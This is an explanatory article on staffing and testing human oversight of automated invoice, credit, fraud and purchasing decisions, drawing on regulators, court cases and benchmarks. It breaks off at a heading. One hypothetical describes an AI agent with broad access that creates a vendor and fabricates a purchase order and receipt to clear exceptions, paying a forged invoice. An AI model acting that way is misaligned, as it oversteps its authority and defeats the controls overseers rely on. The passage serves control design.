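# Human oversight staffing for automated financial and procurement decisions

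## Automated payment, credit and purchasing decisions, and where people enter them

Human oversight of automated financial and procurement decisions is the work of checking, approving, stopping or correcting what software decides about an organisation's money. Most of these decisions are small, and there are many of them. They include whether to pay an invoice, lend to an applicant, hold a payment that looks fraudulent, or buy from one supplier rather than another. Clerks, underwriters and buyers used to make them one at a time. Software now makes many of them, or prepares them so fully that a person only has to click, and the organisation keeps some staff for the rest. How many staff it needs depends first on where in the process they work and which decisions reach them.

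### One invoice, from order to payment

Suppose a company wants 200 office chairs. An employee enters a request, a manager with authority to spend approves it, and the purchasing department sends the supplier a purchase order for 200 chairs at £90 each, £18,000 in all. When the lorry arrives, warehouse staff count the chairs and record the delivery. Some days later the supplier's invoice reaches accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers. Software reads the supplier's name, quantities, prices and bank details from it and searches for the matching purchase order.

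The software then performs a three-way match, comparing the invoice with the order and the receipt line by line. The order records what the company agreed to buy and at what price, the receipt records what arrived, and the invoice records what the supplier has billed. If the three agree, or differ by less than a tolerance the finance department has chosen (2%, say), the software can approve the invoice without anyone looking at it. Accountants call this touchless or straight-through processing.

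In this case the warehouse counted only 190 chairs and the supplier billed for 200. The gap is £900, or 5%, which is outside the tolerance, and the invoice becomes an exception: a case that fails a rule or a confidence test and goes to a person. (A confidence test catches a different sort of trouble, such as a smudged figure that the software may have misread.)

The software must then send the exception to someone who can resolve it. Quantity errors usually go to the warehouse and price errors to the buyer. A changed bank account should go to someone who will call the supplier on a number already on file. In this example, a clerk learns that ten chairs are on back order, gets a credit note for £900, and approves £17,100. The invoice joins the next payment run, a batch of payments that a second employee releases to the bank. After payment, staff can still search invoices for duplicates and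 overcharges and ask for the money back, though this is slower and less certain than catching the error before paying.

### Four points at which a person can act

Before the decision, people set the software's inputs by approving the order, counting the chairs and choosing the tolerance. After the software decides but before the decision takes effect, someone resolves the exception or releases the payment run. While the system runs, a supervisor can watch the approvals and halt them, for instance if payments to one supplier suddenly triple. Afterwards, staff can review what the company has paid and try to recover any mistaken payments.

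The usual terms cover the last three of these. A human is in the loop when a decision does not take effect until a person has acted on it. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Review after the fact starts once the decision has taken effect, so it can only correct errors. Work done before the decision has no such label, and organisations can easily overstate how much oversight it provides. For example, the manager who chose the 2% tolerance influenced how every invoice was handled without looking at any of them.

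These terms fit particular decisions better than whole systems. At the chair company, a person is in the loop for every exception. A person is in the loop for the touchless invoices only if the employee who releases the payment run looks at individual invoices, which seems doubtful with several hundred in a batch. A company's claim that a person remains in the loop can therefore be true of perhaps one invoice in ten. The law has a separate test for whether that person's involvement is meaningful.

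Watching a system is worth much more during the reversal window, the time within which someone can still stop or undo a decision. This window usually lasts days for an invoice but lasts seconds for some other automated decisions.

### Credit, suspected fraud and purchasing agents

A lender's software combines a credit application with the applicant's borrowing record and income to calculate a score for the likelihood of repayment. It approves applications above one cut-off, refuses those below a lower one, and sends the rest to an underwriter. A bad loan eventually shows up as a default, but a wrongly refused applicant borrows elsewhere or gives up, so the lender may never discover the error unless the applicant complains or somebody rechecks a sample of refusals.

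In fraud screening, the automated action comes before human review. The bank's software scores each payment as the customer sends it and immediately holds those above a threshold, with no person involved. An analyst then contacts the customer and releases or rejects the payment. No one reviews a fraudulent payment that scores below the threshold, and if it went by instant transfer, the money may be gone before anyone could have opened a case.

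An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through a series of steps, using other systems as needed. In purchasing, an agent might read ten bids, score them and give a buyer a ranking. The buyer still chooses, but if the buyer opens only the top three bids, the agent has in effect rejected the other seven. A more independent agent places the order itself. Once the supplier accepts, the company may have a contract, and whether it can back out depends on the terms and on how soon the goods ship.

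| Path | Before the decision | Before it takes effect | While the system runs | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Approve the order, count the goods, choose the tolerance | Resolve the exception, release the payment run | Halt approvals when a pattern looks wrong | Search for duplicates, ask for refunds |
| Credit application | Choose the cut-offs | Decide the applications in the middle band | Watch approval rates, pause the model | Reconsider a refusal |
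| Suspected fraud | Choose the threshold | Release or reject the held payment (the hold itself is already in force) | Watch the number of holds, adjust the threshold | Try to recall a payment that went out |
| Purchasing agent | Choose the criteria, approved suppliers and spending cap | Pick from the ranking, approve the order | Suspend the agent's account | Cancel the order, return the goods |

### Who may spend, and why nobody may do everything

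Two older controls determine who acts at these points. One is delegation of authority, an organisation's written list of who may approve which spending, and up to what amount. A team leader might approve up to £5,000, a department head up to £50,000, and the finance director anything above that. When software approves an invoice, it uses authority delegated by someone on the list, even if nobody recorded the delegation.

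Per-transaction limits work better for people than for software. An employee with a £5,000 limit who splits a £40,000 purchase into ten orders of £4,000 is breaking the rules, and colleagues tend to notice. A software agent with the same limit and an instruction to restock can place the same ten orders in a minute without any intent to evade the limit. A daily or monthly cap restricts the agent's total spending however many orders it places.

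Segregation of duties is the rule that no one person or account may request, approve and pay for the same thing. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice, and an honest mistake has to get past a second person. The rule is also standard outside private companies. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, sets the control framework for federal agencies. It includes a separate section on segregation of duties among the activities that managers are to design. GAO revised the standards partly to help managers deal with fraud and improper payments.

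An AI agent with broad access can defeat both controls at once. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) ranks finance agents' authority as their main danger, ahead of invented facts, because an agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments holds powers that financial controls have kept separate for decades.

Suppose a fraudster emails an invoice for chairs from a supplier that does not exist, and the agent that reads the email has access to everything. The agent adds the supplier to the vendor file. Finding no purchase order or receipt, it creates both to clear the errors. The three-way match raises no exception because the agent copied the order and receipt from the invoice, so the payment goes out before anyone reviews it. The match protects the company only when the buyer, warehouse and supplier create their records independently.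 Delegation of authority also fails, because the manager who should have approved the order never receives a request.

Separate accounts for ordering, approval and payment restore formal segregation of duties. They help less if three agents all rely on the same forged email, so there is reason to leave at least one of the records to a person or to a source outside the agents' reach, such as the warehouse count. Companies also vary in how firmly they apply the rule. In *Why Benchmark Your AP Performance?*, a presentation for the accounts-payable benchmarking body IOFM, Scheer (2026) distinguishes departments that document segregation of duties in a policy from stronger ones where the system enforces it and managers review the exception log. In the weaker departments, gaps can build up between audits even when the department passes them.

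### How common the automation is

The available surveys measure different things, and people often confuse their figures. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75% of participating firms were using AI. Of the uses those firms reported, 55% involved some degree of automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. About a quarter of the 55% were semi-autonomous, meaning that the model made a range of decisions alone and people oversaw the critical or ambiguous ones.

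The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, repeats those figures in a draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), but changes their meaning. It gives the 2% as a share of automated decision-making uses, whereas the Bank measured it against all uses of AI. It also classes the 55% as "automated decision-making", which the same document defines as decisions without meaningful human involvement, although the Bank's category was much looser.

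The ICO estimates that in 2024 only 1% of UK businesses, and 10% of large ones, used automated decision-making under the strict definition. It suggests that many organisations describe their systems as decision support because they keep a person somewhere in the process, so the low figure partly reflects how systems are labelled. Among businesses that have adopted AI, 84% say they check its outputs and 67% say they check significantly. These figures are self-reported and don't show what a check involves.

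A newer survey came out on 26 October 2026, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), again with the FCA. Of 196 responding firms, 86% were using AI, as DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports, though the regulators caution against direct comparison with earlier years because the respondents and the questions changed. The 105 firms that completed the full survey also answered questions about agents:

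- 80% had deployed AI agents, and the same share used them for decision support.
- 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules.
- 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions.
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, acting with little human involvement in real time.

This 2% is a share of firms, whereas the 2% in 2024 was a share of uses, so the matching numbers do not mean that autonomy stayed the same. For payments and credit, the more relevant finding is that no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting their plans for the coming year. Agents with these powers are therefore still mostly a prospect in UK finance. Oversight of the agents already in use looks weaker than firms' policies would suggest. According to DIGIT, 94% of firms have firm-wide AI policies or standards, but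 only around half report ongoing monitoring.

Automation is less uniform outside finance. IFOL's *How are AP teams tackling automation, AI, and efficiency in 2025?* (2025), a survey with a commercial sponsor, found that AI adoption in accounts payable had quadrupled in a year, but 66% of teams still typed invoice data into their accounting systems by hand.

### How many exceptions, and how long they take

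The exception rate is the share of all cases that go to a person, and published figures for invoices vary severalfold. Ardent Partners' *State of ePayables (Part Nine)* (2026) gives an average of 18.4%. It reports that the fifth of companies with the cheapest and fastest processing have rates 47% lower than the rest, which works out to roughly 11% against 20%.

Scheer's presentation gives two conflicting sets of numbers. For companies that sell products and have automated their invoices, it grades an exception rate of 2% or less as excellent and anything over 5% as fair or poor. It also gives rough, "directional" figures in which the rate rises from 8% without automation to between 12% and 18% with it, so a typical automated department would be graded fair or poor. The grades are probably best read as targets and the directional figures as closer to experience, especially since they are close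 to Ardent's average.

Automation bought to save labour can raise the exception rate, and Scheer gives several reasons. Software catches mismatches that clerks used to overlook. Strict tolerances flag invoices that a clerk would have accepted as close enough. New software also connects badly with old accounting systems or inconsistent supplier data, which creates new mismatches. The first of these reveals real errors, while the other two mostly produce false alarms, so a department whose rate has doubled cannot tell from the rate alone whether its controls improved. Scheer also argues that automation inflates the rate by taking the easy invoices and leaving people the harder ones. This is true only if the rate is a share of the invoices left to people. Scheer's own formula divides by all invoices, so leaving people the harder ones raises the time per case but not the rate.

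The widest samples on staff time come from APQC, a non-profit benchmarking organisation. Half of the 3,665 companies in its *Number of invoices processed per FTE* process more than 12,000 invoices a year for each full-time equivalent (FTE, the working time of one full-time employee) in accounts payable. At 12,000 invoices and 1,800 working hours a year, that is nine minutes an invoice. Nine minutes is the wrong budget for an exception, because the figure averages invoices that nobody touches with those that take an afternoon, and it covers all accounts payable work.

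The median company takes 5.0 working days to resolve an invoice exception after detecting it, according to APQC's *Average cycle time in working days*, which covers 461 companies. Much of that time is presumably spent waiting for a supplier or a colleague to reply, so the figure is a better guide to the reversal window than to hours of labour. The median company sends payment 15 calendar days after an invoice arrives, according to APQC's *Cycle time in days from receipt of invoice until payment is transmitted*. Five working days are a calendar week, so an ordinary exception can use up about half the time before the payment is due to be sent. This comparison is rough because the two medians come from different samples.

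The queues appear to be lengthening. In the summer of 2025, 80% of organisations got an invoice ready to pay in under a week, but only 52% did by the following winter, according to IOFM's *Slower AP Payments Risk Supplier Relationships*. The share taking more than 15 days rose from 5% to 25%. The surveys covered a little over 150 accounts-payable managers, and differences in who responded may explain part of such a large change in six months, although IOFM has tracked a slowdown since 2024. Scheer describes a pattern that would fit these results, in which the exception rate rises with touchless processing and existing staff quietly absorb the extra cases. Eventually the department has a backlog but looks efficient to the finance director.

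## When human involvement counts as meaningful

Human involvement is meaningful when a person has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. A clerk with a backlog can approve an invoice without reading it, and the accounting system will record the same approval as if the clerk had spent ten minutes checking it. Suppose a supplier bills a company £18,000 for 200 chairs but delivers only 190. To correct the bill, the clerk needs the warehouse's count, time to make a call, enough training to ask for a credit note, and the authority to refuse to pay the full amount. If any of these is missing, the clerk can still approve the invoice, but the company will probably pay for all 200 chairs.

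Data protection regulators and courts have worked out in detail what counts as meaningful human involvement because it has legal consequences. If nobody was meaningfully involved in an important decision about a person, data protection law treats the decision as solely automated and gives that person extra rights.

### The UK criteria

New UK rules, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*. Under Article 22A a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The statute leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, so the ICO has proposed criteria in draft guidance of 31 March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

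- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive. The reviewer should apply it to every decision about a person, so the ICO regards ad hoc spot checks as insufficient. If a lender rechecks 5% of its refusals, at best those 5% have meaningful human involvement, and the other applicants have received solely automated decisions. The ICO also wants a record of how the reviewer took part.

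Its timing rule requires the involvement to come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, and while the reviewer can still change it. Designing the system doesn't count, because that happens long before anyone decides a particular case. Entering the data doesn't count either. Choosing the cut-off score therefore doesn't make a credit manager meaningfully involved in the refusals that follow.

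None of the five criteria covers how long a review should take, which is the figure a staffing plan most needs. The ICO comes closest in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its report on recruitment software. Most of the employers it spoke to believed their software only supported decisions, but they could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The criteria still imply that a review takes time, because reviewers have to read the relevant data to take it into account.

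The guidance is still a draft. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and its *AdTech 3.0* report (ICO, 2026), dated 13 November, still lists the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code on AI and automated decisions is to follow, and the ICO took evidence on AI agents for it until 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The criteria could change, but the central idea predates the new statute and seems unlikely to change.

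### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's equivalent is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits when an organisation may leave a decision entirely to software if the outcome has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In 2017 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities added that human involvement must be meaningful and that oversight must be "not a token review" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). An organisation may still take solely automated decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

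By contrast, the UK now lets organisations automate significant decisions by default, if they tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the outcome and ask for a human. The ICO described the reform as turning "a prohibition with exceptions" into "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

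This gives a UK lender a choice with a large effect on staffing. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications a month. Spending ten minutes on each would take 1,667 hours, the work of about eleven full-time staff at 150 hours a month. If the lender instead accepts that its decisions are solely automated, and 2% of applicants contest them, spending 45 minutes on each contested case would take 150 hours, the work of one person. A lender that hires only that one person cannot describe all 10,000 decisions as having meaningful human involvement.

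The EU Court of Justice has also considered where in a process the decision takes place. A lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 (case C-634/21), the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could have been left without an explanation of the score, because the lender couldn't give one and the agency would not have counted as making a decision.

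The court set no percentage for "strongly", but in the case before it a low score led to refusal almost every time. An underwriter who follows the score that closely is only signing off on a decision the agency has already made.

### Two reviewers who did not count

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases that London drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that two members of its risk team then made the decision. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, internal protocols required them to look at facts beyond those the software supplied.

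On paper, this arrangement is better than what many accounts-payable departments have, but the court held that Uber had closed three of the four accounts by solely automated decision. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the result, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which staff had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. It dismissed the reviews as "only a symbolic act", in the words of Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. The court found human intervention plausible in the case of the fourth driver, whom Uber had interviewed before closing the account.

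The two reviewers may have studied every file, but the ruling depended on evidence, and Uber could not show that they had. An interview is also imperfect evidence, since an employee can conduct one after the outcome is settled, but it at least leaves some evidence that it took place.

The Ola litigation was more about which automated decisions were significant enough to count. In 2021 the lower court found a significant automated decision only in Ola's system of penalties and deductions from drivers' earnings, and not in its earning profiles, irregularity detection or trip assignment (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The appeal court went much further, counting ride assignment, price calculation, driver ratings and fraud-probability scores across the two companies, according to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024).

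The appeal court also held that the right to an explanation of the software's logic applies only to solely automated decisions. A company that shows meaningful human involvement therefore owes less explanation, which gives it another reason to claim that a person decides. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three rulings, Metikoš (2023) objects that software can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision.

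In a later, much larger case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over automatic account deactivations between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has appealed, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The French regulator CNIL, which received the original complaint, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the fine was for a "complete absence of human intervention", even in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. Uber says that the suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

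### Meaningful and effective oversight

A reviewer can do everything the ICO asks and still miss a mistake. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes "meaningful" from "effective" oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Oversight is "meaningful" when a person has real power to monitor the system and takes an active part that improves its decisions, rather than going through a formality. It is "effective" when the person's involvement has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer and more reliable.

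The two definitions overlap, because the first mentions better decisions. The distinction is most useful if "meaningful" describes the reviewer's position and conduct, and "effective" describes what the review achieves. An underwriter who spends twenty minutes on a file and overlooks a forged payslip was meaningfully involved but not effective. An organisation can establish whether involvement was meaningful from working conditions and records, but it needs to know which decisions were wrong to establish whether it was effective.

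The EDPS offers its definitions as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law. It also suggests that, when software only makes recommendations but staff rely heavily on them, the organisation should presume as a precaution that the system is deciding by itself and design the oversight accordingly.

### Most invoices fall outside these tests

The data protection tests apply only to significant decisions about people. Most invoices and company purchases fall outside them, because an invoice from a furniture company or a choice between two corporate suppliers is not about a person. The ICO does not treat software as making a decision when it merely applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The ordinary three-way match might fall outside the tests for this reason too, since a fixed 2% tolerance looks much like such a rule.

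Consumer credit clearly falls within the rules, since automatic refusal of an online credit application is one of the standard examples of a significant effect. Freezing a bank account can also qualify, according to the ICO. Some payables may be covered too when the supplier is an individual. Ola's deductions were, in accounting terms, short payments to self-employed suppliers, and a company whose software deducts money from freelancers' invoices could face the same argument.

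Where an organisation can't tell which people a decision will affect significantly, the ICO advises applying the safeguards to everyone. For the rest of its invoices, a finance department can use the five criteria as a guide and depart from them. For example, it can check only a sample, because the supplier of a £40 box of paper has no right to have a person review its invoice.

### Hard cases

Approval after payment fails the timing rule, however careful the reviewer, because the organisation has already applied the decision. The reviewer may recover the money, but that only corrects the decision afterwards. In a fraud hold, the analyst sees the payment only after the software has stopped it, and so is meaningfully involved in the release but not in the hold. The hold may count as a separate decision, since the Dutch authority treated Uber's temporary suspensions as decisions in their own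 right. Most holds on a single payment are probably too minor to count as significant, though a hold on a house deposit might.

A reviewer who sees only the system's summary, such as "order, receipt and invoice agree; supplier approved; recommend payment", can check whether the summary is consistent, but not whether it is true. If an agent created the order and receipt from a forged invoice, the summary will still be consistent. This reviewer fails the criterion on relevant data unless they know something from another source, for instance that nobody ordered the goods. A link to the original documents solves the problem only if the reviewer has time to open them.

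A buyer who chooses from a ranked shortlist may be meaningfully involved for some bidders and not for others. The ICO describes a recruiting manager who studies the candidates marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. It treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked on each candidate. In a second example, the recruiter reviews every profile, answer and CV, and the ICO accepts that human involvement is meaningful throughout the process. By the same reasoning, if a buyer opens only the top three of ten bids, the other seven rejections are solely automated.

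Ranking is less troubling when it only selects cases for scrutiny, because the people it passes over are left alone, whereas a bidder whom the buyer never looks at loses the contract. The Dutch authority advised that public bodies may let software pick risky cases if a person then meaningfully assesses them and the body has already examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024).

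A junior employee who may reject a recommendation but is penalized for every delay is harder to classify. Suppose an approval takes 90 seconds, a rejection takes eight minutes of notes and emails, and the daily target is 300 cases. Approving all 300 would take seven and a half hours of an eight-hour day, which leaves time to reject at most four of them. The employee has formal authority, and the ICO's criteria don't directly address incentives, but the EDPS warns that people may leave a system's output alone because they fear the consequences of overriding it. The employee's involvement probably isn't meaningful, and training won't change that. Management would have to count a justified rejection as completed work and allow eight minutes for it.

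When an employee releases a batch of 300 payments with one click, whether a person was meaningfully involved depends on the checks made beforehand. If colleagues have already examined each invoice, the click only records that their review is finished. If the employee compared the total with the cash forecast and investigated every changed bank account, the employee has reviewed the total and the few payments to those accounts, but not the other invoices. If no one made any of these checks, none of the payments had meaningful human involvement.

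### The Cigna claims

A well-known example of batch approval comes from the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna used a system to check whether it covered the tests and procedures on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If it did not, the system sent the claim to a company doctor to sign the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described submitting denials 50 at a time without opening the patients' files.

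At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours, about a third of one doctor's working time over two months. At two minutes each, they would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 33 doctors. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors cannot have read the files, although many of the denials may have been correct under the patients' policies.

Cigna responded that the software was a simple tool for matching codes, that it sped up payment to doctors, and that it denied nobody care because the review took place after treatment. The timing of the review is relevant to the harm but not to whether a doctor reviewed the claim. Patients sued in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the case and let others proceed, including claims that Cigna had breached its duties by leaving decisions about medical necessity to software.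 At that stage a judge considers only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling did not establish what the doctors had done.

### What an approval rate can prove

A very high approval rate can result from good software as well as from rubber-stamping, though people often take it as proof of rubber-stamping. If a system is right 99.5% of the time, 50 of every 10,000 recommendations are wrong. A perfect reviewer would reject those 50 and approve 99.5%, only half a percentage point less than someone who approves everything without looking.

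Even an approval rate of exactly 99.5% doesn't identify a good reviewer. One who catches only 10 of the 50 errors, and wrongly rejects 40 sound recommendations, also approves 9,950 cases. More generally, let *e* be the share of reviewed recommendations that are wrong, *d* the detection rate (the share of those errors that the reviewer catches), and *f* the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The override rate, the share of recommendations the reviewer changes or rejects, is then:

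override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

An organisation usually knows only the override rate, which cannot determine three unknowns on its own. The rate is much more informative alongside an independent estimate of *e*, the share of recommendations that are wrong. The reviewer cannot have caught more errors than they made overrides, so *d*, the share of errors caught, is at most the override rate divided by *e*. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and the reviewer overrides 0.2%, the reviewer is catching at most 4% of the errors, and the critics are right about the approval rate.

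The error rate has to come from the cases the reviewer sees. A queue of exceptions should contain a higher share of mistakes than the system's output as a whole, so 99.5% approval is more suspicious there, unless most of the exceptions are false alarms. The number of cases matters too. With an error rate of 0.5%, a perfect reviewer has a 37% chance of finding nothing to reject in 200 cases. In 2,000 cases the chance is below 1 in 20,000, so having no overrides is strong evidence that nobody is checking.

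To estimate *e*, a second person can decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's recommendation or the first reviewer's answer. To measure *d* directly, managers can put known mistakes ("seeded errors") into the queue and count how many the reviewer catches. Past rejections are also worth checking. If managers reversed most of them, or marked the reviewer down for slowness, the reviewer has little authority in practice.

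Time per case and the list of documents opened are easier to collect, but they are better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. A very short time can show that no real review took place, while a long one might only mean that the reviewer left the file open while away. Uber's protocols required its risk team to look beyond the software's information, and the Amsterdam court could have used a log of the files they opened to check whether they did.

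## Which decisions a person should see

Suppose a company receives 100,000 invoices a month, and 1,000 of them are wrong because they are duplicates, overcharge the company, or bill for goods that never arrived. Checking every invoice at ten minutes each would take 16,667 hours a month, so the company leaves most invoices to software and chooses which ones a person opens. Staff can review every invoice, only the exceptions, those above some threshold of value or risk, or a random sample.

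### Four rules of coverage

A router is the software that selects which cases go to a person. In this example, it sends reviewers 8,000 invoices, including 700 of the 1,000 wrong ones. Reviewers catch 70% of the wrong invoices they see. The table uses the same 70% rate for the other rules and is based on the assumption that large invoices are wrong no more often than small ones.

| Rule | Invoices reviewed | Hours | Wrong invoices seen | Wrong invoices stopped |
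|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100,000 | 16,667 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Exceptions | 8,000 | 1,333 | 700 | 490 |
| The 8,000 largest | 8,000 | 1,333 | 80 | 56 |
| A random 8,000 | 8,000 | 1,333 | 80 | 56 |

Reviewing everything stops 210 more errors than reviewing only exceptions, but takes 73 extra hours for each additional error stopped. That may be worth it for million-pound payments but rarely for office supplies. The 70% also seems high for full review, since reviewers probably pay less attention when 99 cases in 100 are fine.

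The value threshold looks poor because the table counts errors rather than the money lost. The 56 errors it stops are all in large invoices and could account for much of the loss. A random sample doesn't focus on large invoices, but it is the only one of the three cheaper rules that can measure the software's errors in decisions nobody would otherwise review. It cannot be the only check on significant decisions about people, because the ICO's draft guidance does not accept spot checks as meaningful involvement.

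American public auditors have long combined these rules. The US Code's *Audits by agencies* (2021) lets an agency head audit payment vouchers by statistical sample where this saves money. When the General Services Administration proposed sampling its utility bills, GAO wanted a full audit of some invoices, a meaningful sample of the rest, and more attention where the government had more to lose (*GSA's Post-Payment Examination of Utility Invoices by Statistical Sampling*). The value threshold is harder to agree on. GAO's ceiling for sampling was $2,500 when the Defense Department asked to sample some contract payments of up to $500,000.

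A recent simulation of SNAP, the US food assistance programme, suggests how much the choice of rule can affect cost. States will soon have to pay part of the programme's cost if their payment errors reach 6% of benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) compared three ways to choose what staff check before payment. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by risk and staff search the riskiest for errors. In the second, a language model flags specific discrepancies and staff check the flags. In the third, staff check the flags in order of risk and then search the cases without flags.

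Risk ranking brought 25 of the 27 jurisdictions at or above 6% below that threshold, flags brought 19, and the combination brought 26. Where both ranking alone and the combination succeeded, ranking typically cost about seven times as much. Some of the combination's advantage comes from assuming that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. Where an error exists, a minute spent checking a flag is therefore 3.2 times as productive as a minute spent searching. The combination stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied these figures, but nobody has yet shown that a language model can flag SNAP errors this well.

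The simulation also shows that flags miss errors that leave no trace in the file. Massachusetts stayed above 6% even when staff checked every flag, because the file doesn't show a job that the applicant didn't disclose. A company has the same problem with a consultant who bills for 40 hours and works 30.

### How a router chooses

A router for invoices usually applies several tests, and failing any one of them sends the invoice to a person:

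- **Rules.** The invoice has no purchase order, repeats an invoice number, or gives a new bank account.
- **Amount.** The total is above a limit, such as £25,000.
- **Confidence.** The model that read the invoice gives some value a low probability of being right.
- **Novelty.** The supplier or the page layout is unlike anything the system has processed before.

Rules are easy to run and explain. The invoice pipeline in *MADP* (2026) checks that subtotal and tax add up to the total, that the invoice date comes before the due date, and that the VAT rate is legal. If the checks pass, the pipeline raises its confidence in those values to near certainty, which saves a lot of review. Staff spend about 45 seconds on each flagged document, compared with 120 seconds to process an invoice by hand. The checks are good at catching misread figures but much weaker against fraud, because the figures on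 a forged invoice can also add up.

Rules and amounts also go out of date. In a worked example in *TRACE* (2026), an AI agent handles a $45,000 invoice using written instructions that require procurement review only for invoices above $50,000. The company has since lowered the limit to $25,000 without updating the instructions. The supplier's record marks procurement review as required, and the purchase order lists procurement approval as pending. The agent ignores both because its instructions for smaller invoices don't mention those fields. A person should have seen this invoice, even though the router followed its instructions.

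Raising the cut-off in a confidence test sends more cases to people and lets fewer errors through, so the cut-off has to satisfy both a limit on errors and a limit on work. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes setting both limits in advance, with the limit on work being the largest share of documents that staff can review. If no cut-off satisfies both, the system does not qualify to process documents alone, and the organisation may not lower the cut-off after seeing the test errors. I suspect this is stricter than common practice, where a growing backlog is a constant temptation to lower the cut-off.

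### Why a confident mistake escapes

A confidence test catches only the mistakes that a model makes with low confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) gives the example of an image model that labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence because its training pictures were unrepresentative. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singaporean bank OCBC, reports a similar mistake with an invoice: a model took the date on which someone printed the page for the date of issue, with 94% confidence.

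Asking the model again does little to show which values it got wrong. Jin and colleagues had two models read each document five times and measured how well agreement between the readings separated right values from wrong ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right value ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Agreement scored between 0.54 and 0.73, and the models' stated confidence did about as badly. Many errors were systematic, with the model giving the same wrong answer every time.

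Low confidence is still a useful signal because errors are more common among uncertain cases, but a company that reviewed only the least confident tenth would not see most of the errors in the following example. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) measured this for models that classify the sentiment of a text. On one dataset, 13.18% of all predictions were wrong, compared with 42.22% of the least confident tenth. That tenth contained only 32% of all the errors, and on a second dataset it contained 44%.

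Catching a model's confident mistakes requires evidence other than the model's own confidence. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) applied simple consistency rules to video analysis and found errors at the 94th percentile of confidence. Jin and colleagues combined three kinds of evidence: whether the value is legible, whether it sits where that field normally appears on similar documents, and whether it passes format rules and agrees with a second model. This raised the AUROC to between 0.91 and 0.997. With errors limited to 10% of accepted values, the system could approve 49% to 72% of values automatically, compared with at most 7% using the models' own signals.

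However, an error rate of 10% is far too high for paying invoices. At 5%, the system could approve only 28% of the values on the real invoices in the test. These error rates are also for single values, and an invoice has many. If invoices have ten values each, and each value has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 40% of invoices will contain at least one mistake.

### Learning to defer

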